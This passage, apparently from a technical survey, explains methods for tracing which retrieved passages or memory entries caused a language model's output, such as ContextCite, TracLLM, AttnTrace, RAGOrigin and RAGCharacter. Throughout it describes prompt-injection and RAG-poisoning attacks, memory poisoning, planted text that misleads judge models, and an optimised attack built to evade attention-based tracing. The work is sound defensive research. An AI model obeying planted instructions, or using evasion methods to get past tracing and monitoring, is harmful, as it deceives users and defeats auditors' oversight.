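TracLLM also found malicious entries in an agent's memory. The researchers gave a medical-records agent 50 stored examples, three of them malicious, and tested five versions of the attack. TracLLM found at least 98% of the malicious entries. Removing the entries it returned lowered the attack's success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%.

The results for citations depended on the model. When GPT-4o chose the citations, it found 88% of the false passages in each of two question sets, matching TracLLM on one and beating it on the other. When each false passage also included "Do not cite this passage", GPT-4o found only 50% and 55%. Such an instruction can't influence a removal test in this way, because the auditor deletes it along with the rest of the passage.

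### Replacing and duplicating a passage

Removing a review also shortens the context and leaves the assistant with four documents instead of five. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) compares removing a passage with two other changes: replacing it with a passage on the same topic that doesn't support the answer, and adding a second copy of it.

They tested questions that require facts from several documents, using Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2. The system retrieved five passages for each question. The model gave an answer, a confidence level, a short rationale and a list of the passages it had used. Jain and Vedam then measured how each change affected whether the answer was correct, whether the model listed the right passages, and how far its confidence was from the truth. They also combined several changes into one number:

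D = 0.5 × (change in the passages listed) + 0.3 × (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (change in confidence)

Removing or replacing a passage reduced accuracy substantially. For Qwen-3 8B on HotpotQA, the average D was between 0.61 and 0.63. Part of that value is automatic, because a model can't sensibly list a passage that is no longer there. If the model had listed only the removed passage and then lists a different one, D rises by 0.5 even if the answer and the confidence stay the same. An auditor should therefore look at the change in the answer separately.

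Adding a second copy usually left the answer correct but changed the model's confidence. An auditor who tested only the answer would miss this change. However, the confidence and the list of passages are the model's own reports, so they have the same weaknesses as its citations.

In another test, Jain and Vedam removed both passages that a question required. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed either one alone. They interpret this as an interaction between the passages, but the drop from removing both shows an interaction only if it differs from the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

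CUE-R measures how useful a passage is for reaching a correct answer, so it needs a question with a known answer. The purchasing manager's question doesn't have one. An auditor could use the same three changes but measure whether the assistant still recommends supplier B. The replacement could be a neutral review of B or the document that the retriever ranked sixth.

Duplicating a context item also tests whether a model treats repetition as additional evidence. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four small models 1,900 questions about invented events, so the models had to rely on the documents provided. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it, and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog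 post, it answered 87.8% correctly.

Copies of a review could still be harmful despite these results. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, no document contradicted another, whereas a purchasing assistant has to weigh competing claims about several suppliers. They cite a study by Schuster and others in which repetition from a single source did sway models when sources disagreed. Ross and colleagues also counted only correct answers, so a copy could have made a model more likely to give an answer without changing the count. For supplier B, the auditor can find out whether copies matter by adding a third copy of the review and measuring the probability again.

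### Changing one relationship in a stored history

An item can be genuine and relevant but still mislead the model because one detail is wrong. Suppose the assistant's memory contains ratings from past orders, 0.9 for supplier B and 0.1 for supplier C. If a faulty database merge or an attacker swaps the two ratings, the memory still contains the same names and numbers. Removing both records would show that they influenced the recommendation, but not whether the assistant used the ratings, the names or the order of the records.

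*REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by changing one relationship at a time and keeping the rest of the history fixed. The table shows what three simple rules would choose after each change. In the original history, B's record comes first.

| Change to the history | Choose the highest rating | Choose the first record | Prefer the name B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | B |
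| Swap the ratings | C | B | B |
| Swap the order of the complete records | B | C | B |
| Swap the names but leave the ratings in place | C | C | B |
| Give both suppliers new names, in the history and the question | B | B | May change |

All three rules recommend B from the original history, so the recommendation alone can't reveal which rule the assistant follows. The changes can.

Some answers will differ between runs by chance. To correct for this, Xu and colleagues run each version of the history twice and calculate

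T = D(between) − ½ × [D(within 1) + D(within 2)]

D(between) is the share of disagreements among all pairs made of one answer from each version. D(within 1) and D(within 2) measure the disagreement between the two runs of each version. If the change has no effect, T averages zero.

The experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 48 histories designed so that different simple rules would lead to different choices. Each history had 24 records of how well four data-sampling strategies had performed. Swapping the scores between strategies gave a T of 0.81, while moving complete records or consistently renaming the strategies gave a T of zero. Astra always chose the strategy with the highest average score, both before and after the swap, so it was following the scores and not the names or positions.

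New evidence did not always correct the effect of swapped scores in the history. In one experiment, Astra read the results of eight trials, ran three more of its own, and submitted a design for a prediction system. Swapping the recorded scores lowered the average quality of the final design from 0.618 to 0.359. Random search started from the same swapped scores, tried three designs at random, and submitted the one with the best result. It scored 0.443. In a second experiment, an agent fixed bugs by choosing among 12 patches. Swapping the scores changed its first choice in 60% of comparisons but its final choice in only 17%.

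Some systems do depend on the order of records. Xu and colleagues tested a memory that held 16 entries and discarded the oldest when full. When the same events arrived in a different order, different entries survived and the model often made different choices. An auditor who restores a memory store from a backup should therefore keep the entries in their original order, or the replay may start from different memories.

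Xu and colleagues also show that turning a memory off can hide how a system uses it. They trained five pairs of small networks to make the same choices with the original records and with none. When the researchers moved the records without changing their contents, one network in each pair made the same choices as before, while the other changed 54% to 80% of them.

ReplayLens needs structured records with a name, a result and a position, so it suits a table of supplier ratings better than a web page. An auditor could run a similar test on a review by swapping the names of B and C and leaving the praise unchanged. If the recommendation moves to C, the assistant is probably following the praise rather than a preference for B. None of the ReplayLens experiments included an attacker. If the audit shows that the ratings determined the recommendation, the auditor still has to compare them with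 the original order records to see whether anyone changed the ratings.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the access they need, the number of model calls they make and their ability to detect copies:

| Method | Access | Model calls | Usual unit | When two items repeat each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities of a supplied text | 1 per item, plus 1 | Any | Both score near zero |
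| Single-text contribution | Probabilities, or outputs compared by wording | 1 per item | Any | Both score high |
| ContextCite | Probabilities of a supplied text | 32 or more | Sentence | They share the credit, and the linear model fits badly |
| TracLLM | Probabilities, or outputs compared by wording | Roughly 1,300 for 200 passages | 100-word passage | Both can keep a high score |
| CUE-R | Outputs, including the model's list of sources and confidence | 1 per change, plus 1 | Retrieved passage | Removing one may change little, and adding a copy tests for repetition |
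| ReplayLens | Outputs | 2 for each version of the history | One relationship between records | Copies stay in the history, so it doesn't test for them |

More model calls don't always give a better answer. Single-text contribution takes relatively few calls and detects copies, which makes it a sensible first test for a long context. If no text produces the output alone, the auditor can use TracLLM to look for texts that produce it together.

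The units also affect accuracy. In one test, TracLLM found 99% of the planted texts when the units were paragraphs, but only 57% of the paragraphs it returned were planted. With sentences, it found 54%, and 72% of those it returned were planted. An auditor could start with paragraphs and then test the sentences inside the few paragraphs returned.

The auditor doesn't need any of these estimates for the supplier recommendation, because five documents have only 32 possible combinations, the same number of runs that ContextCite used for the Antarctica article. If the provider supplies probabilities, the auditor can test every combination and see directly whether the reviews repeat each other or work together. If the provider returns only text, each combination needs dozens of replays, so the auditor might start with four contexts: both reviews, neither, and each one alone.

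## Measuring influence from inside the model

Removing passages and re-running the model can take many minutes on a long context. An auditor may be able to avoid this by using the model's attention weights. The model computes these numbers as it writes each token, and they determine how much information it takes from every earlier token. Anyone who can run the model can get them from one pass over the saved context and the recorded answer. Attention weights don't directly measure influence, but researchers have found ways to get useful scores from them.

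### How attention works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates that list in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes three shorter lists from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update a token with query q, the head compares q with the key kⱼ of each token j up to that point, and converts the results into weights:

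αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

output = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

Suppose the assistant is about to write the name of a supplier, and one attention head compares its query with the keys of three tokens: the word "reliable" in each of the two reviews, and a figure in the price list. If q·k/√d is 2 for each review token and 0 for the price-list token, the softmax gives them attention weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

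### Why a large weight is not a large influence

A weight shows how much of a token's value the head uses, but not what the value contains or how it affects the answer. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give a formula that makes the second point clear. Let z be the model's last hidden state, and let u_B and u_C be the lists of numbers it uses to score the tokens "B" and "C". Then

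log P(B) − log P(C) = z · (u_B − u_C)

If removing a review changes z by Δz, the gap between the suppliers' scores changes by Δz · (u_B − u_C). Even a large Δz has no effect on the choice if it is at right angles to u_B − u_C, but a small change along that direction can determine which supplier the model chooses. An attention head could therefore put most of its weight on a review and still have little effect on the choice, if all it carries over is that the review is in English.

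Another difficulty is that after the first layer, a token's hidden state already includes information from the tokens before it. By a late layer, the full stop at the end of a review may hold a summary of the whole review. If the price list comes after the reviews, its tokens may also contain some of the praise for B, so attention to the price list would carry part of the reviews' influence.

Attention heads are also only some of the components that change the hidden state. Each layer adds the output a of its attention heads and the output m of a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately:

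h(final) = h(0) + Σ over layers l of [ a(l) + m(l) ]

The attention weights don't show what the feed-forward networks do with the information they receive.

Finally, the rest of the model can compensate when one part is removed. In the example above, deleting one review raises the other's weight from 0.47 to 0.88, because the weights must still add up to 1. The reviews' combined share of the weight falls only from 0.94 to 0.88, so the head's output barely changes. Something similar can happen between heads if several carry the same information.

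### The 2019 dispute

Researchers argued in 2019 over whether attention explains a model's output. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues summarize the criticism, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Jain and Wallace could also often change the weights without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that an attention weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted this better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation.

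An auditor can ask the narrower question of whether attention weights predict the effect of removing an item. Later work suggests that the answer depends on the model and on how one combines the heads. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite, the average attention weight over all heads came close to removal-based scores for some models but was very inaccurate for others.

Chlenski and colleagues found that, on yes-or-no questions about a passage, attention patterns were very similar across models but typically explained less than 1% of the variation in the effects of removing a sentence. This is partly because removing a sentence can make "yes" more or less likely, whereas an attention weight is never negative. Attention could therefore track the size of the effects and still explain little of their variation.

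### AT2: learning how much each head should count

Averaging treats all heads alike, although they do different things. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a small model answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. As the model writes its answer, one head puts high weights on the distances of the three field goals in the article, while two other heads put high weights on words unrelated to the question.

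Their method, AT2, uses removals to learn how much each head should count. For a source s, it calculates

score(s) = Σ over layers l and heads h of θ(l, h) × A(l, h, s)

A(l, h, s) is the total weight that a head gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the output. θ(l, h) is the coefficient for that head. The researchers learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples, each with a context, a question and the model's response. For each example, they hid about half of the context at random and computed the probability of the response, repeating this 32 times. They then adjusted θ until the total score of the visible tokens tracked the log-odds of the response as closely as possible. After training, AT2 scores new outputs with the same coefficients, without hiding any of the context.

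Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four collections of questions and news articles. They compared it with ContextCite, which fits a new linear model to each example, using 32 to 256 removals. AT2 was about as accurate as ContextCite with a substantial number of removals, and consistently beat both average attention and gradients. Average attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still performed well. AT2 also worked about as well when its training examples came from a general collection of instructions instead of the task being tested.

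AT2 gave similar results when they used it to trace the answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to sentences in its written reasoning.

Scoring an output with AT2 took less than half as long as one pass through the model, even when AT2 had to recompute the attention weights from saved hidden states. Repeated removal needs at least 32 passes per output for similar accuracy. However, training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 passes. An auditor who has only the saved text must also run the model once to get the hidden states, for a total of about 1.5 passes per output. In that case, AT2 uses less total compute than repeated removal after roughly 2,100 outputs. Averaging attention takes even less compute because it needs no training, but the auditor has to know that it works for the model in question. For a single disputed recommendation, ContextCite would be reliable and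 take less compute than AT2. AT2 makes more sense for a company that audits thousands of decisions by the same model.

### AttnTrace: attention spread over similar passages

AT2's examples came from ordinary documents, but an attacker may plant several copies of the same claim. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on TracLLM, designed *AttnTrace* for this situation. It averages attention over all heads, without learning which ones matter, but makes two changes to how the weights count.

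First, AttnTrace averages over only the five tokens in each passage with the highest attention weights. Attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses these to gather information about the whole sentence. Averaging over every token would dilute this signal.

The second change deals with dispersion. If m tokens have identical keys, a head must give them equal weights, so none can get more than 1/m. With ten copies of a planted sentence, the weight on each copy's matching token is at most 0.10. Wang and colleagues proved a more general limit for tokens with similar keys. In an experiment with a fixed context length, they also found that the highest weight on any planted token fell as they replaced more harmless passages with planted ones.

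AttnTrace reduces this competition by scoring random parts of the context:

1. Select 40% of the passages at random.
2. Give the model the instruction, these passages and the recorded output.
3. Score each selected passage by its five highest-weighted tokens.
4. Repeat this 30 times and add up each passage's scores, then divide by 30.

Each selection would contain two of the five supplier documents. Only one in four of the selections that include a given review would also include its near-copy, so the two reviews would seldom compete for attention. Chance also affects the final score, because AttnTrace divides by 30 however often it selected a passage. A passage normally appears 12 times, and one that appears 15 times gets a score about a quarter higher. More repetitions would reduce the effect of chance.

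In a knowledge-base test like the one Wang and colleagues ran for TracLLM, AttnTrace found 95% of the planted passages for HotpotQA questions, while TracLLM found 80%. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per output, and TracLLM took more than 100.

AttnTrace also handles planted texts that only work together. In the test with false information, one text contained a false claim attributed to an entertainment magazine, and the other contained an instruction to take the answer from that magazine. AttnTrace found 99% of the planted texts in 9 seconds, while TracLLM found 91% in 150 seconds. For pairs of planted instructions, both methods found 98%. Attention has an advantage over removing passages because the model can attend to both texts in the same pass, so AttnTrace doesn't have to test combinations.

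Wang and colleagues tried six styles of planted instruction in long documents, with three copies in each document. AttnTrace found 89% to 94% of the planted passages. Removing the five passages it returned cut the attacks' success rate from between 57% and 86% to between 1% and 3%. This drop is evidence that the removed passages influenced the model's output, which attention scores alone do not show.

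An attacker who knows about AttnTrace might try to write text that changes the output without drawing the model's attention. Wang and colleagues tried this with an optimization program that adjusted a string of words at the start of one planted text. When the program only minimized the model's attention to the planted text as a whole, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 28%. When it also optimized for the attacker's answer, the attack succeeded in 94% of cases, but AttnTrace ranked the planted text first every time. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one optimization method and one position in the context. An attacker might also do better by spreading the text over many passages.

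### Information the model holds and information that changes its action

Investigators with access to a model can also examine its hidden states. For example, they might find that these states distinguish a user's instruction from one in a web page. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether altering such information changes what an agent does. Most of their experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and they repeated some on a smaller Qwen model, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

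The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input, to classify a command as either an instruction to follow or data to process. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction after "Execute this request" but data after "Summarize this note". They used 1,440 prompts per model, some with quotation marks around the command and some without. In the hardest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and the right answer after training, so a probe that relied on quotation marks would fail.

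The probe scored 0.924 on Qwen and 0.918 on Llama. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data. Guessing would score 0.5, and a classifier that used only visible features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508. The models' hidden states therefore contain information about a command's role that those features don't explain.

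To test whether this information affects actions, the researchers used activation patching, which copies all or part of a hidden state from one run into another. They took 100 pairs of user requests, with one request in each pair calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. They stopped the calculator run just before the model named a tool and copied in the hidden state from the weather run. They tried copying the whole state, only the part along the "role direction" (the line from the average state for data to the average state for instructions), and everything except that part. The table shows how often the model switched to the weather tool.

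| Layer | Whole state | Role direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

In an easier version of the probe test, the probe already identified role perfectly at layer 4. It can thus read role many layers earlier than the layers where altering the state along this direction can change the choice of tool.

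These patches do not show that the model chose a tool because it recognized an instruction. Both requests in each pair came from the user, so any difference between them along the role direction must have come from something other than role, probably something related to the tool. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested sensitivity to changes along the direction, not the effect of role alone.

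Their experiments with real injection attacks give better evidence of the gap between readable and effective information. They used AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, where an agent sometimes obeys planted text and sometimes ignores it. Instead of copying a state from another run, they changed the hidden state h by

h ← h − λ × max(0, h·d − μ) × d

Here d is the chosen direction, μ is the average of h·d on harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the edit. If the state lies further along d than it normally would, the edit pushes it back.

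Without edits, 34.6% of 240 attacks succeeded. Edits along the role direction at layer 20 left the rate at 33.8%, about the same as edits along a random direction. Yet in a separate set of 192 runs, the role direction partly distinguished runs in which the agent obeyed planted text from those in which it didn't, with a score of 0.727 at that layer. Edits along a direction calculated from the difference between obedient and resistant runs in the same workspace lowered the success rate to 21.2%.

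An auditor might find that a probe reacts strongly to a planted line in one of the supplier reviews. The Slack results show why the auditor could not conclude from this alone that the line changed the recommendation. The auditor would also have to alter or remove the line and measure the effect.

The effect of an edit also depended on where the researchers made it. In 96 other runs on Qwen, attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time with no edit. Editing the last token before the action reduced this to 31.3%, and editing the tokens of the planted text reduced it to 28.1%. Editing a random token elsewhere in the context left it at 83.3%. The results on Llama were similar.

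The model may also have compensated for some of the edits in these runs. Editing the last token was less effective at layer 24, where 54.2% of attacks still succeeded, than at layer 20, where 31.3% did. The difference was greatest in runs that had reached at least their third step, with success rates of 84.1% at layer 24 and 38.6% at layer 20. When the researchers edited the whole tool output at layer 24, the overall rate fell to 32.3%. One explanation is that after the last-token edit, the model retrieved the planted instruction again from the unedited tokens. The experiment doesn't identify which components did this. In an audit, finding no change after editing one position is therefore weak evidence that a document had no influence.

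Directions also transferred poorly between sources of text. A direction calculated from tool outputs reduced attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had almost no effect on attacks through Slack or stored memories. A direction calculated from memories did work on memory attacks. An auditor would therefore need known examples of attacks through the same channel before using such an edit.

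*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for faithful attribution. Scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the interventions must produce states that the model's training has prepared it for. Strong edits may not meet the second condition. The 240-run Slack experiment used λ = 32, which pushes a state past the harmless average to a point 31 times as far from that average on the other side. The model may never have been in such a state. Deleting a document can also produce an unusual input, but the model still computes its own hidden states from text.

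### When the auditor can't see inside the model

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal their attention weights or hidden states. According to Chlenski and colleagues, these services offer at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, and the Claude and GPT-5 families don't offer even those. An outside auditor may therefore run the saved context and recorded output through an open model as a stand-in. CausalArmor, a defense for agents, also measures influence with a stand-in.

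Using an open model as a stand-in for a closed one can work well for tracing planted text. Wang and colleagues ran AttnTrace on Llama 3.1 8B to trace the outputs of five closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It found 87% to 92% of the planted instructions and 93% to 100% of the false passages. These were easy cases for a stand-in because the planted text contained the answer the closed model had given. If an auditor asks why an assistant preferred B to C, several documents might each offer a reason, and the stand-in could weigh them differently from the closed model.

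Chlenski and colleagues measured how often models differ in this way. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read, and removed one sentence at a time from the prompt. They compared the models using r², the share of the variation in one model's results explained by another's. The median r² between two models was 0.72 for their answers, measured as the log-odds of "yes", and 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence. Repeated measurements gave an r² of at least 0.91, so random noise doesn't explain the disagreement. When they removed single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.17.

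Models agree on answers partly because both tend to answer correctly. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the median r² was 0.50 for the answers and 0.43 for the removal effects, so most of the gap between the two disappeared. This makes the influence scores look less unusual but no more reliable, since in either comparison the stand-in leaves more than half of the variation in the other model's influence scores unexplained.

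The disagreement comes mainly from the direction of the changes inside the models. After a removal, the size of the change in the last hidden state was similar across the open models (median r² of 0.84), but its alignment with the difference between "yes" and "no" was not (median r² of 0.20). A stand-in can therefore respond strongly to the same sentence as the original model but shift toward a different answer.

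Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o, to predict which sentence of the passage influenced GPT-4o most. In the third of questions where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for chance. For the other two-thirds of questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its own answer didn't help to identify the cases where it was a good stand-in.

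*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) found that, across five pairings of models, stand-ins that repeated the original model's actions more often did not consistently give better attribution. Two small Granite models reproduced the recorded actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B did when it served as its own stand-in, but they ranked the correct sources higher with the study's own method. However, annotators had marked which sources were correct, so a model could score well by finding the document that justifies an action without showing which document caused the original model to take it.

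In the supplier audit, the auditor could use a stand-in model's scores to choose which documents to test first. If the original model is still available, the auditor can remove those documents and count how often the original still recommends B. If the vendor has withdrawn the original, the auditor has only the stand-in's scores and should report them as evidence about a different model.

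## Tests with planted text: how often traceback finds the source

In a real audit, the auditor usually can't check whether a traceback method has identified the right documents. If the method traces a decision to the two reviews of supplier B, the auditor may have no independent way to find out whether somebody planted them. Researchers therefore test methods by planting text themselves, so that they know the right answer, and counting how often a method finds it.

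### How the tests work

The tests follow roughly the same steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer, choose a wrong answer, and add several texts that promote the wrong answer to a knowledge base.
2. Put the question to a question-answering system, and keep the case if the system gives the chosen wrong answer.
3. Give the traceback method the question, the wrong answer and the knowledge base, without revealing which texts are the planted ones.
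4. Compare the texts it flags with the planted texts.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM and AttnTrace in much the same way, but those methods return a fixed number of passages. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, the two methods described next, can flag any number, so researchers score them with two error rates:

miss rate = planted texts the method fails to flag / all planted texts

wrong-flag rate = harmless texts the method flags / all harmless texts it examines

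The papers call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Both rates count texts rather than cases, so they don't give the share of harmless cases in which a method would flag something, which an auditor also needs to know. Researchers may also remove the flagged texts, ask the question again, and record how often the model still gives the attacker's answer.

### RAGForensics: asking a model to judge each text

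Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present RAGForensics as the first traceback system for retrieval-augmented generation. It works in a loop:

1. Retrieve the five texts that best match the question.
2. Show a language model the question, the wrong answer and one of the texts, and ask whether the text tries to induce that answer. Repeat this for each text.
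3. Remove the texts that the model labels "yes", and retrieve again.
4. Stop when the model has labeled five texts harmless.

The judging model is prompted to ignore its own knowledge, disregard whether the answer is true, and write a short explanation before the label. Each removal lets lower-ranked texts move up, so the loop can find planted texts that were not in the context when the system gave the wrong answer.

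RAGForensics measures support instead of influence, because it relies on the judging model's assessment of each text's content. In the supplier case, the model might well label both reviews and the price list "yes", since all three favor B. RAGForensics would then remove them and keep retrieving until it had five documents that do not favor B.

The team tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, a collection of Bing search queries. They used two attacks that plant false passages and one that plants instructions, with five planted texts per question. They gathered 50 wrong answers for each attack on each dataset. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the texts.

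RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. These percentages come from small samples. On Natural Questions, for example, a wrong-flag rate of 0.8% is about two texts out of 250.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the answering model which texts it had used. Its answers identified nearly all the planted instructions but missed 17% to 33% of the false passages. A filter for oddly worded text found none of the planted texts on Natural Questions, at either of two settings.

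Raising the number of planted texts per question from 5 to 40 made little difference to the error rates. But the context had room for only five texts, so at least 35 of the 40 could not have influenced the answer. Finding those texts helps an operator clean the knowledge base but does not show what caused the answer.

After the team removed the flagged texts, the system never gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions or MS-MARCO, and gave it in 6% to 12% of the HotpotQA cases. But its new answers were often wrong or missing. It answered correctly in only 40% to 56% of cases on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and in 80% to 84% on MS-MARCO. If removing the reviews changes a recommendation from supplier B to supplier C, the auditor learns that the reviews affected the recommendation, but not that C is the better supplier.

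### RAGOrigin: combining three scores

RAGOrigin, a later paper whose team included all seven RAGForensics authors, reports tests of its new system that exposed a serious weakness in RAGForensics.

RAGOrigin first narrows the search from millions of texts, usually to a few dozen. It ranks the whole knowledge base by how well each text matches the question, then works down the ranking in groups of five. It gives each group to the question-answering system as the only context, and a separate model checks whether the output contains the reported wrong answer. The search stops once at least half of the groups tested have failed to produce that answer. For example, if planted texts fill the first two groups and only those groups produce the wrong answer, the search stops after four groups, leaving 20 candidates.

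It then gives each candidate text u three scores:

- ES(u), the embedding similarity, measures how well u matches the question according to the system's own retriever.
- SC(u), the semantic correlation, measures how well a language model can predict the words of the question after reading u.
- GC(u), the generation score, measures how probable the wrong answer is when the model has only u and the question.

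The name "semantic correlation" could suggest a comparison with the wrong answer, but the answer plays no part in that score. For the generation score, let r₁ to rₘ be the tokens of the wrong answer and q the question. Then

GC(u) = (1/m) × Σ over j of log P(rⱼ | u, q, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁)

SC(u) is the same kind of average, taken over the tokens of the question. RAGOrigin converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a text lies above or below the average candidate, and averages the three:

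RS(u) = [z(ES) + z(SC) + z(GC)] / 3

Finally, RAGOrigin uses k-means clustering to divide the candidates into two groups, so that each text's score is close to its group's average. It then labels the group with the higher average as planted, without needing a preset cutoff.

Of RAGOrigin's three scores, only the generation score depends on the output. It closely resembles TracLLM's single-text contribution, though RAGOrigin computes it with a stand-in model. An honest page that answers the exact question a buyer asked would score high on the other two. When there has been no attack, k-means still produces two clusters and RAGOrigin labels one of them as planted, so an auditor needs other evidence of an attack before using RAGOrigin.

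The candidates must include more than the retrieved texts for the clustering to work. When Zhang and colleagues limited the candidates to the top five, RAGOrigin missed up to 80% of the planted texts in some attacks, probably because planted texts often filled all five places. With no harmless texts to put in the lower cluster, the procedure divided the planted ones instead.

The main tests covered nine attacks on five question collections, with knowledge bases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Each attack planted five texts per question, and the tests used 100 wrong answers for each attack on each collection. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B calculated the semantic correlation and generation scores. RAGOrigin missed at most 1% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones. Tracing one answer cost at most $0.0004 in GPT-4o-mini fees and took about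 two seconds of computing. RAGForensics had a similar running time and cost.

Five of the attacks made the system give a specific false answer, and the other four made it refuse to answer. The table shows the range of results on Natural Questions for RAGOrigin and four alternatives.

| Method | False answers: missed | False answers: wrongly flagged | Refusals: missed | Refusals: wrongly flagged |
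|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–3% | 0% | 0–1% |
| RAGForensics | 0–1% | 4–5% | 61–80% | 0–2% |
| Answering from each text alone | 6–29% | 9–47% | 0–4% | 0–4% |
| ContextCite | 27–35% | 26–33% | 24–36% | 24–36% |
| Flagging oddly worded text | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

RAGForensics again did well on false answers but missed most of the texts that caused refusals. With the flagged texts removed, the refusal attacks still succeeded in 55% to 97% of cases across the five collections. Zhang and colleagues explain that the planted instructions misled the judging model. That model has to read the hostile text to assess it, so the text can influence its verdict as well as the original answer.

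One test, adapted from the RobustRAG defense, has the model answer from each text alone and flags the text if that answer shares keywords with the wrong output. It caught nearly all of the texts that caused refusals. For these attacks, checking how the model answered from each text was much more reliable than having a model judge the text. The test often failed on attacks that caused false answers, where it wrongly flagged up to 47% of harmless texts.

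ContextCite's poor results warrant some caution. The team attributes them to ContextCite's reliance on a single measure of contribution, but repetition among the five planted texts probably mattered too, as it did in the TracLLM tests. ContextCite also produces scores rather than yes-or-no answers, so its error rates depend on where the researchers set the cutoff.

RAGOrigin worked almost as well with a half-billion-parameter model in place of Llama 3.1 8B. It still missed none of the planted texts on Natural Questions and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the harmless ones. Because such a small model was enough, these planted texts were probably easy cases, like those in AttnTrace's tests on closed models.

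Two other tests covered problems an auditor would face when tracing a wrong answer some time after it was given. In one, the team added ten relevant texts per question to the knowledge base between the wrong answer and the trace. In the other, a model reworded the wrong answer, as a user reporting it from memory might. RAGOrigin missed no planted texts in either test and wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless ones.

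### RAGCharacter: finding the words inside a passage

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag whole texts. If B's agency had planted one sentence in an otherwise honest trade article, removing the article would also remove useful information. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which tries to locate the responsible words.

In one example, a user asks for the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another describes Sydney as the largest city but not the capital, and a planted passage says Sydney is the capital. The model answers "Sydney".

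RAGCharacter starts from a saved record of the exact context and where each passage lies in it. It first tries a shortcut: it finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, masks those words, and runs the model again. If "Sydney" remains the answer, it searches in stages:

1. Mask up to five passages, one at a time, and select the one whose removal most weakens the wrong answer.
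2. Mask up to five sentences in that passage, one at a time, and keep the most influential.
3. Mask up to 12 shorter pieces of text.
4. Shorten the best piece by repeated halving, down to a minimum of four characters.

The method skips later stages when an earlier one succeeds. If the wrong answer persists after the selected text is removed, it can repeat the process twice. Each round needs at most 23 replays before the halving stage, including the shortcut. The method needs only the model's written answers, so an auditor could use it with a closed model.

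Cui and Liu tested six models, including Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, with five attacks on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. Their main measure is the overlap between the characters that the method marks, M, and the characters that belong to the planted claim, P:

overlap = |M ∩ P| / |M ∪ P|

If the planted claim has 40 characters and the method marks 50, including all 40, the overlap is 0.8. The study also reports the share of marked characters that are wrong, 20% in this example. It calls this share a false-positive rate, but the share does not measure the same thing as the wrong-flag rate in the other two studies.

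RAGCharacter's overlap, averaged over the six models, ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and from 0.67 to 0.94 on MS-MARCO. Between 0% and 23% of the characters it marked were wrong. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin had an overlap below 0.1 on Natural Questions, but they mark whole passages, which limits their scores on this measure. Cui and Liu therefore added a step that extracts a short text from each flagged passage. On the four models with public weights, the extended versions scored between 0.19 and 0.81, while RAGCharacter scored between 0.74 and 0.97.

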